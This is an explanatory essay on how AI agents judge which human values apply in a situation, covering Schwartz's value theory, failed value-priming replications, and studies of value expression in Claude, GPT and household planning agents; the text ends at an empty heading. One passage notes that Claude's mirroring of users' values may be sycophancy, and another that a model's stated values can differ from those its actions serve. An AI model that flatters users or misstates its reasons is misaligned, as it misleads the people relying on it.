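# How AI Agents Represent Which Values Should Be Active in a Given Context

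## Values, contexts and language model agents

A language model agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide what to say or do next. Some agents imitate people in games and simulations of social life, while others carry out tasks or give advice. A person cares about many things at once, and which of them matter in a decision depends on the situation. People work this out without much thought, but it is a problem for both kinds of agent.

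In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with a scenario about an office worker at the end of the day. She has been debugging software since morning, ate chips for lunch and a heavy burger for dinner, and now feels groggy and stressed. She can go to the gym, join friends at a bar, have a late-night meal or go home to sleep.

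A value is a broad goal, such as independence or comfort, that a person uses to judge actions across many situations. The worker's value profile is a list of scores for how important each value is to her in general. Zhang and colleagues gave their worker 0.9 for self-direction (roughly, independence) and 0.4 for hedonism (pleasure). The context is all the information available to her, or to an agent standing in for her, including the hour, the burger, the four options, and memories such as what she did on earlier evenings. Value activation is the degree to which a value bears on judgement or action in a particular situation. It can change over the course of a day even though her profile stays much the same. The term is unrelated to activations inside a neural network, which are the numbers its units compute.

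### Ten values and a questionnaire

Zhang and colleagues take their list of values from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose original theory has ten values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz derives values from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of the individual, the need for people to coordinate, and the welfare of groups. Since everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in every culture to recognise the values, though they rank them differently.

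| Value | The goal behind it |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently: choosing, creating, exploring |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
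| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature |

The ten values form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge because they share a broad goal. An action that serves one value can also serve its neighbours, but it tends to get in the way of values on the opposite side. Schwartz sums up these conflicts in two dimensions. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) is opposed to conservation (conformity, tradition and security), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (universalism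 and benevolence). Each value shades into the next, so the boundaries between them are a matter of convenience, and a later version of the theory divides the same circle into nineteen values.

Zhang and colleagues describe the tired worker's hedonism as suppressing self-direction after an exhausting day. But these two values lie on the same side of the circle, and the theory gives no general reason for one to suppress the other. They compete here because the worker is tired and has time for only one activity that evening. The definition of self-direction also doesn't single out going to the gym. A person might exercise out of achievement or stay in bed as an act of independence, so even a correct value profile doesn't settle which action serves which value.

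The numbers in a profile come from survey answers. Survey researchers long relied on attitude questions about separate areas of life, such as religion, politics or work. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) argues that these questions give only a piecemeal picture of what moves people. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire instead measures broad motives, and does so indirectly. Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so they can answer without an abstract theory of their own values.

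Averaging the items for each value gives ten raw scores. Because some respondents agree strongly with every item, researchers often then subtract each respondent's own average over the whole questionnaire. A respondent who averages 5 on the hedonism items and 4 overall gets a hedonism score of +1. Someone who answers 5 to every item scores 0, because hedonism matters no more to them than the other values. Schwartz generally prefers these relative scores to raw ratings because, he argues, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values that favour an action and values that count against it.

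The resulting profile is fairly rough. Schwartz reports how well the items for one value agree with one another, on a measure with a maximum of 1. The average is 0.57 for the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses and 0.64 for the 40-item version. The questionnaire is also designed to leave out context. Schwartz notes that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones, which are all that a standard profile records, and that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family.

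### Relevance, importance and the passing moment

In a short introduction to his theory, Schwartz says that a value shapes what someone does only if the situation makes it relevant, which tends to activate it, and the person considers it important. Relevance depends on the situation, and importance depends on the person. Deciding whether to return a lost wallet makes benevolence and conformity relevant for anyone who finds one, but those values won't shape the choice of a finder who is indifferent to them. Similarly, a value that someone cherishes has no effect in a situation where it isn't relevant.

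Schwartz gives no formula for combining a value's importance with its relevance, but multiplication is suitable because the product is zero if either is zero. For example, the tired worker's importance scores are still 0.9 for self-direction and 0.4 for hedonism, and the relevance figures here are invented. On a free Saturday morning, the relevance of self-direction is 0.8 and that of hedonism is 0.5, so the products are 0.72 and 0.20, and self-direction leads easily. After the day of debugging, the relevance figures are 0.3 and 0.9, so the products are 0.27 and 0.36, and hedonism leads. Her profile is the same in both cases, so an agent that used only the profile would still put self-direction first after the day of debugging.

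The sum also shows two ways an agent can go wrong. It may have the person's priorities right but misread the situation, or read the situation correctly but get the priorities wrong. These mistakes need different fixes.

Research on how people perceive situations offers indirect evidence on how far anyone can judge which values are relevant without knowing whose situation it is. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* (Kesberg and Keller, 2018) reviews research in which people rated situations for features such as duty, sociality, conflict and deception. Differences between situations accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between individuals accounted for the other 30 per cent. Raters who had not been present agreed substantially with those who had. These results suggest that much of a situation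 can be judged without knowing who is in it, but the features rated are not values, and the individual differences are too large to ignore. People may choose situations that suit their values, or see the same situation differently because of them. The paper's own study of 238 people found a few such links, such as people who valued power reporting more situations involving deception, but no clear overall pattern.

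Schwartz says that values hold across situations, but also that a situation has to activate them. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019, with Schwartz as a co-author) reconciles these claims by distinguishing value traits from value states, a distinction borrowed from personality research. A value trait is what matters to a person in general, and it shows in patterns of behaviour over months. A value state is what matters to the person at one moment, as a guide to a single act, and it depends on both the trait and cues in the situation. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is more sensitive than others to occasions for kindness, but does not behave kindly on every occasion. In these terms, a value profile is a list of traits, and value activation corresponds to states.

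The distinction also explains how a person can hold opposing values and still act. According to Schwartz's theory, a single act cannot serve both tradition and stimulation, but a person can attend a religious service on Friday and go paragliding on Saturday.

States have to be measured differently from traits. Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for seven days. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing in the past fifteen minutes and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. They reported 9,416 acts in total. This method, called experience sampling, records behaviour while memory is fresh, and the open question lets participants report activities that researchers would not have thought to list. It still relies on self-reports. Schwartz holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and mainly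 become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. If he is right, participants based some of their ratings on what they later inferred must have mattered to them.

### Value priming and its replication

If activating a value drives behaviour, people should act on a value when an experimenter activates it. Psychologists have tried this with priming, in which exposure to one thing, often a set of words, affects how people respond to the next. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, distinguish these experiments, which bring a value to mind, from experiments that try to change how important the value is to someone. For example, a film may bring hedonism to mind in a viewer who cares little for it.

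*Motivated decision-making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) reports six studies that are the classic experiments here. In one, as Russo and colleagues describe it, participants unscrambled twenty sentences containing words about the environment. Priming environmental values made people pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight, and choose greener products, but only if those values were central to their self-image. In other studies, when the experimenters heightened people's focus on themselves, those with central altruistic values gave in line with those values. The results closely match Schwartz's two conditions, since priming makes a value relevant and centrality to the self is a strong form of importance.

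Later experiments seemed to extend the finding to opposing values on the circle. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) reported that priming a value increased behavior that fit it and reduced behavior that fit the opposing value. People primed with security cleaned more and showed less curiosity, while priming self-direction had the opposite effect. People primed with achievement solved more of a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, and those primed with benevolence solved less and helped more.

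Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues (2016), in *Subliminal Influence on Generosity*, tested the idea with real money. They flashed words at more than 300 people for 17 milliseconds just before each of ten decisions about giving to charity. Half of the design used words linked to universalism and half used neutral words. Across all participants, the universalism words had no detectable effect. Among those who had scored above the median on prosocial values a week earlier, donations rose by 11 per cent, or 17 per cent with all statistical controls included. This resembles Verplanken and Holland's pattern, but it did not hold when the experimenters excluded participants who had been able to read at least one of the supposedly invisible words.

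The record since then is poor. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* is the most direct test of priming values. Its two studies, with plans fixed publicly in advance, tried several established priming methods on a large online sample and a sample of the general population, and found no strong or consistent effect on either values or behaviour. People's values did correlate with their choices, as in earlier research, but this does not show that the values produced the choices.

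Research on priming in general suggests the same conclusion. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 published findings as closely as possible. The repeats had 30,372 participants, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. Of the 18 attempts that involved at least one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was 0.002 standard deviations. The studies covered many kinds of priming, so these results are not specific to values. Dai and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Priming Behavior*, a meta-analysis that statistically pools the published literature. According to Mac Giolla and colleagues, Dai's team considers priming real and robust even after corrections for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction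 can be relied on to fix a badly biased literature. The large independent repeats seem to be better evidence than the meta-analysis.

Defenders of value priming can fairly reply that Verplanken and Holland claimed an effect only in people who hold the value, so finding no average effect across everyone does not refute them. But an effect in part of a sample should still shift the average somewhat, and similar claims have a poor record. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes what happened to a famous finding that words about old age make people walk more slowly. Several studies failed to reproduce it, and journals published them as discoveries of special conditions under which the effect appears. Verplanken and Holland's condition that people must hold the value may be real, or it may be another supposed discovery of that kind. Until an independent team confirms their result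 with a plan fixed in advance, it is better treated as an illustration of Schwartz's claim than as proof.

The failure of primes does not show that situations like the tired worker's have no effect on behaviour. A prime is a passing hint unrelated to the choice that follows, whereas her fatigue, the hour and the four options change the drawbacks and benefits of each action for her. The failure does remove the clearest experimental evidence that activating a value causes people to act on it. An agent designer who borrows the theory should know that most of the remaining support is correlational.

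### Which values are active, and which ought to be

The discussion so far has been about which values influence a person, which is easy to confuse with which values should. The worker may go to the bar on most such evenings because her colleagues pressure her, but that doesn't mean an assistant planning her evening should give weight to their approval.

An agent succeeds on the descriptive question if it matches the values people act on, and on the normative question if it matches the values people judge ought to count in the situation. Records of what the worker did on similar evenings help answer the descriptive question. To answer the normative one, somebody has to ask her or other people what should have counted, and their answers may differ from the records and from one another.

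The right standard depends on the agent's task. A simulation of how a city's office workers spend their evenings needs the descriptive standard, and it would be useless if the simulated workers always went to the gym, even if that would be healthier. An assistant giving advice needs something closer to the normative standard, but it should also account for what its user is likely to do, because advice the user will never follow doesn't help.

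The phrase "value alignment" hides this difference. In AI research it usually suggests that a system behaves as it should, but Zhang and colleagues use it for a descriptive score of how closely the spread of values in a simulated population matches the spread among real people. By this standard, an agent does well if it reproduces a rude person's rudeness. Their agents learn partly from Reddit, and although the researchers filter out extreme hate speech, they keep some human imperfections for realism and warn that the agents may produce toxic or biased content.

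Schwartz's theory does not settle the matter. His claim about relevance and importance describes what moves people, but he also defines values as the standards by which people decide what is good or justified, and people can fall short of their own standards. The worker who values her health but orders the late meal anyway has acted on one value and may judge her choice by another the next morning.

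### How language model agents work

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. A developer makes it into an agent by writing a program that gives the model a context and converts its output into an action, such as a message, a purchase or a move in a simulated town. The model that produces the agent's words or actions is the acting model. In one set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe, the context consists of a user's value scores, a self-introduction, some past reviews and the details of a business, and the acting model writes the review and rating that this user might have given. The developer can change the agent's behaviour by changing the instructions, without changing the network.

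Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on a smaller, more specific collection. For example, fine-tuning a model on thousands of real reviews makes the reviews it writes more like them.

Models can be trained on examples to copy or on preference pairs, each of which has two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Training on these pairs makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. What the model learns depends on why one response is preferred. Zhang and colleagues prefer responses that fit a person's values in a nuanced way over responses that caricature those values. Someone who built pairs from the same scenes but preferred the kinder response would teach the model something different.

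An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or some other item. A network learns to give similar numbers to items it treats as similar, which places them close together. "I need an early night" and "I'm exhausted" share hardly any words, yet a good embedding puts them near each other. A program can then use arithmetic to compare a situation with a value, or a candidate action with a person's history. Closeness depends on what the training rewarded, so two texts can be close because they share a topic, even when the values behind them conflict.

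With these tools, a developer can choose which model judges which values are active. It can be the acting model itself (self-evaluation), a separate model that labels the values a situation raises (a relevance labeller), or a separate model that is trained on records of what people did and scores the agent's candidate actions (a behaviour-trained verifier).

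## The case for letting the acting model judge which values apply

Self-evaluation is the simplest of these arrangements because the developer needs no second model and no records of behaviour to train one. Language models already express different values in different contexts, even when nobody has asked them to think about values. How much this helps self-evaluation depends on whether those values suit the contexts.

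### Context already changes the values models express

The largest body of evidence comes from real conversations. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers called for interpretation and not just facts, and prompted a Claude model to name the values in them. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. The study therefore measures value expression, meaning the values that a reader or rating model finds in a finished response. The rating model wrote its own short labels instead of choosing from a fixed list like Schwartz's, and produced 3,307 of them.

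A few labels turned up in all kinds of conversation, such as helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Many others depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of AI governance, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a value was unusually common in a given task by calculating how many conversations would combine the two if they were unrelated. They subtracted that number from the actual count and divided the result by the variation expected by chance. Any score above 4.33 was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and historical accuracy scored 24.55 in discussions of controversial history. That score rules out chance, but scores grow with the amount of data as well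 as the strength of the link, so it doesn't mean that most of those conversations expressed the value.

Some of the dependence on task may come from how the values are labelled. A model free to invent labels can include the topic in them, and the study's labels include "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy". Huang and colleagues see these as autonomy taking different forms in different settings, but a stricter reader could count them as one unchanged value. Human reviewers judged 98.8 per cent of the extracted values accurate, which makes it unlikely that the model fabricated them but doesn't settle how finely to divide values. People who ask about relationships may also differ from people who ask about history, so the study cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the user.

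Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey covering religion, politics, economics and social life. They kept each question the same and changed only the situation, using 625 invented situations that combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Each model therefore answered about 150,000 prompts.

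To turn answers into value scores, the researchers marked each question as counting for, counting against or being irrelevant to each of Schwartz's ten values. They then weighted each possible answer by the model's probability of giving it. For example, if agreeing with a question adds 1 to security and disagreeing adds 0, a model that agrees 70 per cent of the time gets 0.7 towards its security score from that question.

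Social norms significantly affected scores for eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. The situations also affected how consistent a model's answers were, as well as their average. These results cover only answers to survey questions, though, and the researchers themselves marked which attitudes correspond to which values.

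Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents' actions in *Agent-ValueBench*. They built 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task sets two values against each other without mentioning the conflict. For every task, they prepared two example runs, one favouring each value, and identified observable steps that distinguish them. A judge model then scores an agent's whole run for each value, giving each step 0, 1 or 2. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring guides.

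Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks to carry out. The models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, showed strikingly different priorities as agents than they had as chatbots. The researchers also offer a theorem that the two sets of priorities match for every possible model only if both settings turn a model's dispositions into behaviour in exactly the same way. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't establish that the settings differ. The experiment is better evidence, but it changed the method of measurement along with the setting, since models were judged on the option they picked in one and on a whole run in the other.

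Dong and colleagues' results on harnesses avoid this problem. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its standing instructions and tools and carries out its actions. They ran three models in four harnesses, with the same tasks and scoring. Conformity ranked seventh among Schwartz's values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a plain harness, but second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source one. Moving from the plain harness to OpenAI's Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29, but raised the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 from 4.18 to 7.67. A developer therefore can't assume that a harness will affect one model the way it affects another.

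### Telling an appropriate shift from any other

The harness results show why a shift in priorities isn't enough. The agent's priorities changed even though the task and the interests at stake stayed the same. Part of this change may be defensible, since a harness's instructions might give good reason for more caution. But it is hard to see why the same harness should make one model more closed-minded and another less.

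A shift also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose the emoji that belonged with a tweet, five times per tweet, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. Over half of the items got inconsistent answers. If the same prompt can produce different answers, one changed answer in a new context is weak evidence that the context caused the change.

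The next step is to check what causes the shift. A tester could write pairs of contexts for the tired office worker. One pair would differ in something that matters, such as whether she slept well or has been up since five. Another would differ only in wording, the order of her four options, or the harness. A model that judges values well should give different answers within the first pair, at least when the difference is large enough to alter the choice, and the same answer within the second.

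Even that doesn't show whether it changed in the right direction and by the right amount. Judging this requires a reference from outside the model, such as her past evenings or her own view of what should have counted. None of the three studies compares its shifts with such a reference. Huang and colleagues face this problem with mirroring, where Claude expresses the same value as the user. Mirroring occurred in 20.1 per cent of the conversations where the user expressed a value and Claude was supportive, but in only 1.2 per cent of those where Claude strongly resisted. These counts are consistent with both apt responsiveness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the researchers leave open which it is.

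A model can also go wrong by failing to shift which values it applies. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o their office worker's evening scenario 100 times. With her self-direction fixed at 0.9, the model sent her to the gym almost every time when her hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93 per cent of the time when it was 0.6. The researchers call this unrealistic, because even independent people often rest after an exhausting day. They are probably right, but the test includes no record of what such people did. It also varied her profile but not the evening, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o would have chosen differently for a rested worker.

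### Self-evaluation step by step

So far the models have shifted without being told to consider which values apply. Explicit self-evaluation makes this a separate step. Zhang and colleagues wrote a general version of it to represent the many published agents that reason about values through prompts alone. It works as follows:

1. The program assembles the context from the present situation and the most relevant items in the person's history.
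2. The acting model reads the context and the person's value profile and proposes an action.
3. The model proposes two more actions, making three candidates.
4. Under a different prompt, it scores how well each candidate satisfies the person's values in this context.
5. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score and returns to step 3, where two new candidates challenge it.

The researchers chose three candidates per round to imitate the few options a person can weigh at once, and they ran the loop for zero, one, two, four or eight rounds. The model keeps its first proposal if there are no rounds, and over eight rounds it considers up to 17 actions, the original and two more per round.

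Suppose the model first proposes the gym for the office worker, then adds going home to sleep and having a late-night meal. If it gives the gym an invented score of 0.6, sleep 0.7 and the meal 0.4, it keeps sleep. In the next round it might add the bar and a short walk before bed. If the walk scores 0.8, it replaces sleep, perhaps because it supports her independence and still lets her get the rest she needs.

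The acting model is also the evaluator here. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for both proposing and scoring. They built this procedure as a baseline, and their own design replaces the scoring step with a verifier trained on human behaviour.

The procedure is meant to take account of values in context, but no step in it identifies which values are active. The scoring prompt contains a fixed profile and a description of the situation, and the model returns one number per action that combines relevance and importance. If the model sends the exhausted worker to the gym, a developer can't tell from the score whether it overlooked her fatigue or overrated how much she cares about independence. Asking the model to rate the relevance of each value first would make this visible, and would still count as self-evaluation.

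### A household agent that estimates gains in value

A more elaborate design separates the two parts. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, an agent that lives alone in a simulated home and receives no tasks, so it has to decide for itself whether to clean, read, eat or sleep.

The researchers adapted Schwartz's list by dropping power, tradition and universalism, which they thought irrelevant to one agent living in a house. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", or looking after the home, and split security into bodily and environmental security. They also added "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing ordinary things with care, and kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement, for a total of seven values.

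Each agent has a persona, a list of weights for how important the seven values are to it. A language model estimates how much a plan would gain on each value, and the total is the sum of weight times gain:

ΔV = w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇

The gains are supposed to depend only on the plan and the state of the world, and the weights only on the persona. For example, reading provides more enrichment if the agent has turned on the light first, and wiping a clean table again gains almost nothing. The formula resembles the product of importance and relevance, except that a gain is assigned to an action in a situation rather than to the situation itself, so it also reflects how much good the action would do.

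Suppose an agent weights achievement at 0.9 and bodily security at 0.5, again with invented numbers. When it is exhausted, sleep gains 8 on bodily security and studying gains 4 on achievement. The weighted totals are 4.0 for sleep and 3.6 for studying, so sleep comes first. When the agent is rested, sleep gains only 1 and its total falls to 0.5, so studying ranks well ahead.

One prompt has the model propose a series of goals, such as a filled cup or a clean table. A second has it act as critic, estimating the gains and looking for a better plan, and the proposer then revises. The main experiments used four rounds of critique and revision. A conventional planning program, not a language model, works out the physical steps for each goal. If the program finds no way to reach a goal, the language model revises it. After each success, the model also reviews the remaining goals and may merge or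 reorder them.

ValuePlanner behaved as intended in the case most like the tired worker's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave an achievement-minded agent two starting states, and when it started exhausted, it slept before pursuing its achievement goals. This is a single scenario that the researchers selected as representative. It was also easier than noticing from a conversation that someone is worn out, because the agent received its energy level as an explicit fact. In addition, the definition of bodily security mentioned managing energy, and the critic's instructions suggested checking whether a plan leaves the agent depleted and should include rest.

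ValuePlanner's plans scored an average of 17.08 across ten scenarios, made from five personas and two starting states, against 11.91 for the best of four other designs. The evaluator used the same formula that the critic was designed to maximise, so a high score partly reflects optimisation for that formula. A separate measure compared each agent's priorities with those the evaluator inferred from its behaviour, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. ValuePlanner scored 0.80 and the simplest design, which picks one goal at a time, scored 0.81, so the more elaborate process didn't make the agent's priorities easier to recognise.

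The proposer and critic are both GPT-4.1, so the agent evaluates itself when it decides what to do. A different model, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, scored the finished runs. This difference matters for two human studies that the researchers present as support for their approach.

In the first study, 13 participants saw pairs of runs from different agents in the same scenario, along with the persona and the starting state. They chose which run better served each of the seven values and which was better overall. There were 20 comparisons, repeated five times. The researchers report a strong correlation between people's choices and the evaluator's scores. In the second study, participants watched 16 ValuePlanner runs without seeing the persona and ranked the values they thought the agent held. Each run received three judgements, for a total of 48. People's rankings were clearly closer to the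 true personas than random rankings were.

Both samples are small, and beating random rankings is an easy test to pass. The first study suggests that GPT-5 judges gains in value much as people do, but GPT-4.1 made the decisions, and nobody compared its estimates with human ones. The second study is better evidence about GPT-4.1, since the model's choices conveyed something of the assigned persona. Neither study tested whether a person with those priorities would have acted the same way, or whether the agent prioritized the right values in the circumstances.

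### Written guidance in deployed assistants

Developers of assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT write down how the model should weigh competing considerations, train it on that guidance, and leave the judgement in each conversation to the model. The model usually works without a value profile of the user or an explicit sum of gains.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies mostly on Claude's judgement. A few hard constraints apply whatever the context, such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. For other requests that might cause harm, Anthropic lists unranked considerations to weigh, including privacy, autonomy, creative expression, access to information and individual wellbeing. It does say that if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy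 and generally lean towards autonomy. Claude may also give more latitude to a user who asks about maximum doses of a medicine if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more emphasis on who gives the instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, and then the user's. Below these are default guidelines, which the model can set aside if the context implies that the user wants something else. So the model can drop a default towards caution or formality in one conversation and keep it in another without anyone mentioning it. Both documents set a standard for how the model should behave and don't predict what the user would do.

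A model can be given such a document to read, but both companies also train on the text. Anthropic uses Claude itself to produce training material from the constitution, including conversations where it is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, introduced in 2024, a model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out poor answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself. A further stage of training rewards answers that the judge model rates highly. The finished assistant does its own judging, which it learned partly from the judge model's assessments.

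There is some evidence that broad guidance turns into specific values in use. Huang and colleagues found that many of their labels fit the older principle that Claude should be helpful, honest and harmless. "Historical accuracy", for example, is a form of honesty, and "child safety" a form of harmlessness. But the conversations they studied date from before the 2026 constitution, and they had no version of Claude without the training for comparison, so they can't tell how much the guidance contributed.

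Dong and colleagues gave three agents a written ranking of five moral values, chosen to differ as much as possible from each agent's usual one. When the ranking was in the prompt, agents put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the right place, while a random ordering would average 1. When it was in a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7, though this counts only the best harness for each agent. GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole ranking. Where and how a model receives guidance evidently matters a great deal. However, the experiment imposed one fixed order on every task, so it tested whether agents obey a ranking, which is almost the opposite of weighing values by situation.

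### Why the acting model may be the best judge

The best argument for self-evaluation is that the acting model has the most information. Suppose the office worker mentioned an early hospital appointment twenty messages ago. The acting model can connect it with tonight's choice, but a separate model that receives only "choose an evening activity" cannot. The acting model also has access to the candidate actions, which affect which values are worth considering. For example, health matters more when the options include a gym than when they are two films.

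This is a practical advantage, and a developer could remove it by also passing everything to the second model. It also depends on the context being complete. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, a search program retrieves only part of the person's history because all of it won't fit, and the acting model can't weigh a memory that the search missed.

A judge that isn't tied to a list can also handle values that nobody thought to include. Practical and epistemic values, such as thoroughness and logical coherence, make up more than half of what Huang and colleagues found in Claude's answers, and they observe that few established lists of human values cover the epistemic ones. Even for an imaginary house with one occupant, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to cut, merge and invent values to make Schwartz's ten usable. A model that reasons in ordinary language can recognise that a request for a eulogy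 calls for tact towards an estranged brother, even if no one has defined that value beforehand. However, open-ended labels are hard to count and compare, as with "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy".

A model that evaluates itself can also give reasons. ValuePlanner's critic has to explain what is wrong with a plan, and an assistant can tell the office worker that it suggested sleep because she sounded exhausted. She can reply that she has been looking forward to the bar all week, and the assistant can reconsider. This exchange is valuable even if the first judgement was poor. The assistant's explanation is weaker as evidence of how it reached its choice, because the values a model states can differ from those its actions serve.

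Finally, the acting model can start without a record of anyone's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their alternative on about 1.1 million entries from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. A new assistant may have nothing comparable, and a new user has no history at all. Even an existing history would be a poor guide in some situations, such as when someone has just lost a job or become a parent, while a general model has at least been trained on text about many people in those positions.

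The main objection is that the model makes the same mistakes when judging actions as when proposing them. If GPT-4o-mini's representation of an independent person is crude, it will propose crude actions and then score them highly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reply that language models are often better at checking a plan than at producing one. That is plausible when a plan leaves out turning on the light, because checking the plan can reveal the missing step. It is less convincing for the tired worker, because reviewing the same evening gives the model no new information about what she cares about.

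## The case for a separate model that labels the values a situation raises

A developer who doesn't want the acting model to evaluate its own work can use a separate model, a relevance labeller, for part of the judgement. The labeller determines how relevant each value is to the situation, without information about who is involved. A questionnaire measures how important each value is, and a program combines relevance and importance before the acting model responds.

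### Kaleido and where its labels came from

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early labeller called Kaleido. Given a short description of an action, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates values that might bear on it. It then rates how relevant each value is and classifies it as supporting the action, opposing it, or possibly either. In this example, honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's wellbeing is relevant and supports it, and economic wellbeing is irrelevant. Kaleido has no fixed list of values, and it also covers rights and duties.

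GPT-4 generated most of the training data. The researchers took 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi, an earlier model that makes ethical judgements, and prompted GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties at stake in each. This produced 218,000 entries, which they used to fine-tune a smaller open model.

GPT-4 listed values but didn't grade their relevance. The researchers therefore treated the values it listed for a situation as relevant, and used values from its lists for other situations as examples of irrelevant ones. They acknowledge that this trains Kaleido to predict something closer to whether GPT-4 would mention a value than whether a person would find it relevant.

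Crowdworkers reviewed a tenth of the dataset, with three people checking each entry. All three rated the value, right or duty as good 91 per cent of the time, and all three agreed with the label for whether it supported or opposed the action 87 per cent of the time. They were also asked for anything GPT-4 had missed, but made suggestions in only 0.35 per cent of cases. That low rate may reflect the effort of thinking up a new value after reading a plausible list as much as the quality of the list. Another 613 people from varied social groups, all in the United States, reviewed values for 100 situations, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

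The results were weaker when the researchers tested relevance directly. They collected 18 judgements on each of 700 items and compared the share of people who called an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), depending on the model's size. That is well beyond chance, but even the highest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in people's judgements. Kaleido is therefore a poor guide to how many people will think a value matters, even though people readily accept the values on GPT-4's lists.

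The model's relevance scores are still good enough to filter out bad suggestions. The full system generates 100 candidates, then discards those with low relevance and removes near-duplicates. Across 200 situations, people preferred the main version's lists to GPT-4's 55.5 per cent of the time. Without the relevance filter, this fell to 51.9 per cent, even though the lists were longer and people generally liked longer lists.

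Kaleido's labels also change with the details of a situation. For "Leticia kisses Marco", health is hardly relevant and consent could count either way. If Marco is sick, health becomes relevant and counts against the kiss, and if he doesn't agree, consent counts against it. These examples are illustrations rather than a measured result, but a tester would look for this kind of selective shift. The researchers also checked whether Kaleido generates values on both sides of every question, even when one side has none. They wrote ten plainly bad actions and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido generated nothing in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones.

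The researchers reach an overall verdict on an action by multiplying each value's relevance by its direction, for or against, and adding the results. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and counts against the lie, while the friend's wellbeing has a relevance of 0.8 and counts for it. The total is −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, which is slightly against the lie. A user can set any value's weight to zero, but otherwise the sum is the same for everyone.

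### Multiplying relevance by importance

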